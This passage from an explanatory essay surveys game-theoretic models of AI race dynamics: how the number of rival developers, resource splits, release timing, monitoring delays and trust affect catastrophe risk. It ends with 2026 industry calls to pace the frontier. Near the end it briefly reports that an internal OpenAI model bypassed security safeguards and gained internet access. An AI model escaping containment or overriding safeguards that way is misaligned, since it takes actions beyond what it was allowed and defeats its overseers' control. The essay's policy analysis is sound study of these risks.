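| 5 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 83% | 34% |

The last column supports the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can help when capability matters a lot. They compare two teams with five, but the benefit does not last when the number rises to ten. A team with one rival chooses full safety if its capability is at least 1.5. With nine rivals, it would need a capability of 5.5, which is impossible when μ is 4, so all ten teams take risks.

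The risk is always lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, and it always falls when enmity falls. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge. They add that splitting teams up would help only in rare cases, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

### The same change in Polborn's game

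Armstrong and colleagues' model differs from Polborn's in many ways, so comparing the two does not show which difference matters. Polborn notes in a footnote that only the successful team's safety counts in the Armstrong model, and we can test whether this difference matters by changing it alone.

Suppose Polborn's players hold the same contest, but only the winner's activity level can trigger the catastrophe. A player who goes one percent further gains as much as before. The extra danger now matters only if that player wins, which happens with probability 1/N, and it then costs the player 1 + π. Going further does not pay if

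α(N−1)π / (N(1+π)) ≤ ε(x)

This marginal condition has 1 + π where the original had N + π, which is enough to make the left side rise with N instead of falling. The next table uses the usual prize ratio of 0.5, a decisiveness of 1 and a straight-line risk curve.

| Players | The highest level decides | Only the winner's level decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 21.1% |
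| 10 | 4.1% | 23.1% |

An extra rival makes a small lead less valuable in both columns. In the second column, it also makes a player's own recklessness less dangerous to that player. This second effect is stronger, so the risk rises as players join, as with pollution.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Polborn later co-wrote a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion about rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

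In one race model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value is negative. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

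A small example that is not in their paper reproduces all these results. AGI can arrive at any time, at a rate proportional to the industry's total spending on speed. If the industry spent its whole pool of resources on speed, AGI would take one year to arrive on average. The chance that a firm's AGI causes doom equals the share of the firm's resources spent on speed, and only the first AGI matters. The prize ratio is 0.5, and firms discount the future by 5 percent a year.

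| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 11 years | 0.37 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 6.6 years | 0.06 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 5.6 years | −0.04 | 17.9% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 5.0 years | −0.12 | 20.3% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 4.7 years | −0.17 | 22.1% |

A firm that moves money from safety to speed makes only its own AGI more dangerous. With two firms, it has an even chance of being the one that builds AGI, so it bears much of the added risk. With ten firms, it will probably not be first, so the added risk deters it less. A lead is also worth less with ten firms, but this does not fully offset the weaker deterrent. Each firm therefore spends a larger share on speed, and since the total pool of money is fixed, total speed rises.

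The critical size in this example is 2 plus the prize ratio, or 2.5 firms. Three firms would all prefer that nobody built AGI, but none gains by quitting. If one quit, the other two would slow down a little but still run a 15 percent risk, so the value of AGI to the firm that quit would fall from −0.04 to −0.15. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they raced, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

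This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule for everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. But warning of disaster while building the technology is weak evidence for the model, because a company head who thinks AGI is dangerous but expects to handle it better than anyone else would do the same.

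### Mergers, resource limits and public projects

In the example, merging three firms into two lowers the risk from 17.7 to 15.1 percent, and merging ten into five lowers it from 21.4 to 19.8 percent. A single firm still runs a risk of 8.8 percent because it is impatient for the prize, whereas Polborn's lone developer stays completely safe. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that the danger makes people more impatient, so they invest less in preventing it.

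Limits on computing power can backfire when there are few firms. If AGI has a positive expected value, firms hurry partly because they are impatient. Well-funded firms will reach AGI soon anyway, so they can devote a larger share of their resources to safety, and a limit makes them less able to do so. If AGI has a negative expected value, firms gain by delaying it, and spending on safety delays it. More resources bring AGI closer whatever any one firm does, which weakens this reason for caution, so a limit helps. The effects in the example are small, at most two percentage points when resources double. Dziuda recommends combining fewer competitors with support for those that remain.

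According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm can also gain by committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to spending only 10 percent on speed. The other firm then cuts its spending on speed from 15.1 to 13.7 percent, and the overall risk falls to 12.1 percent. The firm that commits is about 6 percent better off, while its rival's expected payoff almost doubles. The committed firm would gain even more by secretly breaking its promise, so the commitment has to be credible to rivals.

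Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It might reach AGI more safely than a company would, and encourage companies to be more careful. The second effect seems to depend on whether the companies benefit from the project's success. In the example, if a public project has the same resources as each of the two companies and devotes 5 percent of them to speed, the overall risk falls to 14.1 percent. But the companies become slightly less careful, devoting 15.6 percent to speed, because they have one more competitor. If each company gains half as much from the project's success as from its own, that share drops to 14.4 percent and the overall risk to 13.0 percent.

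### Why Polborn's two models disagree

In both the 2025 game and the 2026 model, choosing more safety makes a player a weaker competitor. The most obvious difference between them, that safety uses up resources only in the 2026 model, therefore does not explain why extra rivals have opposite effects.

The risk also rises when the pool of resources is not fixed. If every newcomer in the example brings as many resources as each of the first two firms, the risk goes from 15.1 percent with two firms to 22.7 percent with ten. The fixed pool does affect total speed, since newcomers with their own resources would speed up the industry even if every firm divided its money as before.

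The most important factor is when a player suffers from its own recklessness. In the 2025 game, a player who goes slightly further adds a danger that can kill it even if another player would have won. In the 2026 model, a firm endangers itself by reaching AGI with too little safety, so the added danger matters less to a firm that is less likely to reach AGI first.

The 2025 game fits AI better if systems could become deadly before any developer has won, and if the level of freedom at which this happens is the same for every developer. The 2026 model fits better if the danger comes from a single decisive invention whose safety depends on the work of the firm that makes it.

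### Deploying early or waiting for a rival to try

Choi and colleagues consider two firms that have built their systems and must decide when to release them. Each system is unsafe with a known probability. A firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend that period on tests that may find a fault. If a released system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later.

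Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, an unsafe system costs its owner as much as a safe one earns in a period, and testing finds every fault. A firm that releases early and succeeds gets 90 percent of the market if its rival releases later. The table gives a firm's expected profit, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the firm does | Unrelated faults | Both systems safe or both unsafe |
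|---|---|---|
| Waits, as does its rival | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Releases early while its rival waits | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Waits while its rival releases early | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Releases early, as does its rival | 0.30 | 0.18 |

In both columns, the firms as a pair do best if both wait. With unrelated faults, a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But both may release early if each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. When the two systems are alike, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early.

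A head start is worth having only if there will be a competitor to keep out. If the faults are unrelated, a firm with a safe system may find that its rival's is unsafe, and it gets the whole market without having hurried. If the systems are alike, a firm with a safe system will face a rival whose system is also safe. Similarity therefore strengthens the race, even though it doesn't make either firm's system more likely to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues point out that most language systems now derive from a small set of foundation models, so similar faults are plausible.

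Similarity can have the opposite effect when testing is less reliable. A firm can then learn from a rival's release whether its own system is safe, without releasing it first. Suppose the systems are alike, each has a 59 percent chance of being unsafe, tests find 80 percent of faults, and the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. Each firm would earn 0.115 if both released early and 0.099 if both waited. But a firm earns 0.164 if it waits while its rival releases early, and only 0.066 if it releases early while its rival waits, so both wait.

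This delay costs the firms money but may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. They recommend making firms liable for enough of the harm. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the right liability is half the total harm, because the firm receives only half the benefit. Firms would still race for market share under liability, so they also recommend reducing first-mover advantages and, where that is difficult, regulating releases directly.

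Their model has little bearing on extinction, since nobody could withdraw a system afterward. It also has only two firms throughout, so it shows what would happen if they decided together but not the effect of adding a third.

### Fewer developers or more?

Gan also varies the number of laboratories in the AI race used earlier to show how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. In the main version, a given pace is equally dangerous for the industry however many laboratories there are. Gan calculates a 53 percent risk of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

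| Model | Who can trigger the catastrophe | What safety costs | What the prize depends on | What an added rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn (2025) | Any player, at one shared threshold | Strength in the contest | Strength relative to rivals | Can lower the risk if the prize ratio is at most 1 and large jumps do not pay |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner | A lower score | Capability minus safety | Raises the risk, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability |
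| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firm that reaches AGI | Resources for speed | Reaching AGI first | Raises speed and risk when firms split a fixed pool |
| Choi and colleagues | Either firm, by releasing an unsafe system | Delay and market share | Having a safe system and releasing it first | Not covered, but competition between two firms can cause early or late release |
| Gan | Any laboratory | A later arrival | Arriving before rivals | Raises the risk in the cases calculated |

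The case for encouraging more developers as a safety measure is weak. It rests on Polborn's game and on a narrow range of cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Polborn's game, a third player barely lowers the risk in the usual example, and even a small independent danger cancels that benefit. Developers using very different methods would weaken the race in Choi and colleagues' model, but they would also bring more independent dangers.

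Reducing the number of developers has better support, but the benefit depends on how few remain and which ones leave. In Gan's calculation, going from five laboratories to four changes nothing, because the laboratories race at the highest possible speed in both cases. In Polborn's game, buying out a cautious company while a reckless one stays would slightly raise the risk.

Cutting the number of developers to one helps most in all the models that allow the comparison, but it is the hardest step to take. A merger within one country leaves foreign rivals in the race. Choi and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report's warning about single points of failure. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all relied on one system, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once.

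In Gan's model, a rule that applies to every developer lowers the risk much more than removing one developer does. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent. Making all three follow the pace that is best for them jointly lowers it to 6 percent, though AGI-like systems then take 69 months to develop instead of 18. If only one of the three adopts that pace, the other two slow down partway and the risk is still 57 percent. These figures assume a very dangerous technology. With a less dangerous one, where the race between three carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

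Competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. Gan notes that guidance from the US Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and joint standards instead of banning them. The model gives some reason to treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, since the pace affects the danger to everyone. But each laboratory would still gain by secretly speeding up, so the agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

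## When players can watch each other and stop

Polborn's players choose once, so a player who holds back cannot change what a rival does. Companies that develop a technology over several years can do better if they can watch each other, because a company that stops may persuade its rivals to stop too. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two papers on this in 2026, one about companies that stop for good and one about companies that can pause and start again.

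### How far two firms will go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that improve their technologies at the same steady speed until they stop. Along the way, each earns profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. As in Polborn's game, the danger depends only on the more advanced technology, as if it were approaching an unknown threshold. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

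At every moment, a firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how fast it would bring on a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find two limits on where the firm stops by changing what it believes about its rival. For the upper limit, the firm believes its rival has just stopped at the same point. Any further step would put the firm ahead, so it stops only when the danger outweighs that advantage. For the lower limit, the firm believes its rival has made no progress at all. The firm is then nearly a monopolist and has less to gain from pulling further ahead.

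In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between these limits. Either both firms stop together at the upper limit, or they stop at different times and the later one stops below it. The lower limit depends on the assumption that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage by which progress raises a firm's profits.

The limits can be far apart. In the example used earlier, a firm that could not take customers from its rival ran a total risk of about 22 percent. If a lead of one year's progress instead wins 73 percent of the market, the paper's formulas give a total risk of 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper one.

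### Why they stop at the upper limit

Suppose both firms have reached the upper limit and are still racing. If the first firm stops, the second sees this immediately and stops too, because the upper limit is the point where a firm no longer benefits from going further if its rival has stopped level with it.

The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that if it stops, the race will end with the two firms level. If it went on, the best it could hope for would be that its rival stood still, and even then the danger would outweigh the gain, so it stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms, because the last one racing would stop, the one before it knows this, and so on.

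This removes the worst outcomes of Polborn's game, in which players could get stuck at any level above the best equilibrium. To compare the two games, suppose that each of two firms gets a steady benefit of 1 from surviving, plus a share of a prize worth π according to Polborn's contest rule. The upper limit then equals the best equilibrium given by the marginal condition, though neither paper makes this calculation. In the usual example, two firms that watch each other therefore never go above a risk of 9.1 percent, which is the lowest risk at which two players who choose once can settle.

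The firms in *Racing to Ruin* lose only their profits in a disaster, which changes the effect of extra rivals. Suppose N firms share a fixed prize by the contest rule. A firm that raises x by one percent increases its share by α(N−1)/N percent and lowers the chance of survival by ε(x) percent. The upper limit is therefore where

ε(x) = α(N−1)/N

Polborn's marginal condition gives the same result when the prize ratio is very large. A very large ratio fits these firms because they earn nothing after either total defeat or a disaster. Adding rivals therefore raises the upper limit. With a decisiveness of 1 and a straight-line risk curve, the risk at that limit is 33 percent for two firms, 40 percent for three and 47 percent for ten.

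### When firms find out late

A company may not learn for some time that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps racing, so the rival loses customers and is still in danger.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which both firms would be better off stopping immediately. If their unit of time is a year, a firm's profits grow by 50 percent a year from its own progress and shrink by 25 percent a year from its rival's. Racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. If both firms stop, each can expect the equivalent of ten years of its current profits. If both race until disaster strikes, each can expect about 1.2 years' worth. A firm that stops while its rival never does can expect about 0.7 years' worth.

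If each firm trusts the other to be rational, racing until disaster is an equilibrium here only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but they may first wait each other out, because the firm that stops second keeps the small lead it gains before it notices that its rival has stopped. When detection is fast, this lead is hardly worth waiting for, and the paper proves that the firms' expected overshoot beyond the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

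### When firms do not trust each other

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. Such a rival could be rational in the ordinary sense but believe that the danger is tiny.

Two rational firms can now end the race by both stopping at an agreed time, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. The table shows how much trust (the probability that the rival is rational) each approach requires in the same example. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

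| Average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped | Both always race until disaster if trust is below | Stopping first pays if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.3% |

When trust is between the two figures, rational firms might stop together immediately or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. Above the higher figure, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. For example, with a two-year delay and 50 percent trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 percent.

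The trust needed to avoid certain disaster first rises as detection gets faster, then falls. A firm with 8.3 percent trust in its rival could stop under a joint agreement if the detection delay were four years, but not if it were two years or one. At six months, stopping is possible again.

This happens because faster detection makes it harder for firms to stop jointly but easier for one firm to stop first. Under a joint agreement, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for that proof is very dangerous if it takes years to arrive, but when it comes quickly, waiting adds little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops. A firm that stops first, however, wants its rival to find out as soon as possible. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first is worth the risk, and the firms no longer need to stop at the same moment.

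So better monitoring can backfire, but only over part of the range, and in this example only when trust is very low. A firm needs little trust to stop because racing is so dangerous, and stopping so profitable, that it has little to lose by stopping even if its rival probably won't follow. If the danger were milder, it would need to trust its rival much more.

### Pausing until safety catches up

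The argument for the upper limit depends on firms being unable to restart. If they could, the threat of a restart could keep a race going past the limit or lead both firms to stop sooner. Danger might also remain after everyone has stopped, because the technology already in use is unsafe. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers this second possibility and finds that firms already facing severe danger race for longer, since they have less future to protect.

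*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both features. Two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than that maximum, which the firms cannot influence. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. If it goes above that level, both firms are in danger until safety knowledge catches up, even if they pause. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does.

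Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 30 percent. Safety advances half as fast as firms can race, and the danger is the same however far ahead of safety they get. (These numbers are not from the paper.) Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace.

Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 5 percentage points. When the danger is below 5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain it, because either would do better by racing, however its rival responded. Above 5 percent, pacing together is an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium up to 20 percent, because a firm whose rival always races has no reason to slow down.

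Above 20 percent, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead could slow to the speed of safety and keep both firms safe until its rival caught up. It would give up 20 of the 40 points of growth it gets from racing, but avoiding the danger would be worth more. When the danger grows with the distance from safety, the paper replaces it with the constant danger that would make racing equally bad, and the same two limits apply.

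If the danger is 10 percent a year and firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, each firm can expect the following, measured in years of current profits.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 3.3 |

If the firms had to choose once without seeing each other's choice, both would race. But if they can watch each other and react at once, a firm that starts racing will get 3.3 instead of 6.7, because its rival will race too and get the same. It therefore does better to keep pacing and get 4.0.

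Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as firms can race, the two limits would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2.5 and 10 percent. Patience also makes pacing easier if the danger grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous years.

An agreement can come too late, though. If the firms are already far ahead of safety, they would have to pause for a long time while still in danger. In the example with a 10 percent danger, two firms that are level with each other would rather race than pause if safety needed more than about 18 months to catch up.

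### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A new capability brings no profit or danger until the firm deploys it, and the rival can't see it before then.

The lag lets a firm build a lead in secret. If the lag is 18 months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that races will be nine months of full-speed progress ahead when its rival notices. The rival can start racing too, but cannot erase that lead. The next table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows the longest lag at which pacing can last in the same example.

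| Danger per year when ahead of safety | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | None |
| 6% | Racing and pacing | About 3 months |
| 10% | Racing and pacing | About 18 months |
| 15% | Racing and pacing | About 46 months |
| Above 20% | Only pacing | Any |

Both firms racing is also an equilibrium with a lag of any length, even when the danger is above 20 percent. (The paper uses a looser definition of equilibrium for this part.) So a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

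Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an AI testing organisation, work inside the company. Faster detection can only help here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because the firms do not suspect each other of being crazy.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh had recent statements by AI company leaders in mind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

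In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. It says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then called in September for slower progress so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. This proposal is close to the idea of pacing in the second paper. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

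Public agreement did not immediately slow development. In early November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

Anthropic took more concrete steps on 30 November. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

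These delays are real sacrifices, but they are weak evidence that the companies have reached a pacing equilibrium. OpenAI's delay followed a security failure, and Amodei described Anthropic's as proactive, so neither shows that a company slowed down because it saw a rival do so. The 14-day wait is also short. With four such models a year, the waits would total only eight weeks, and the company could use the new models for other work in the meantime.

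The companies' proposals that would apply to everyone are closer to the policies the models support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay proposes laws that include a limit on how fast AI improves itself and outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees. These evaluators could shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive, provided that rivals learn what the evaluators find.

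In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed until the two are level. A leader that wanted rivals to slow down equally would be asking for more than it would get under this strategy.

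A slowdown by American companies might not be enough either. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how far to trust a rival to stop. An evaluator inside an American company can show China that the company has slowed down, but can't show the company what Chinese developers are doing.
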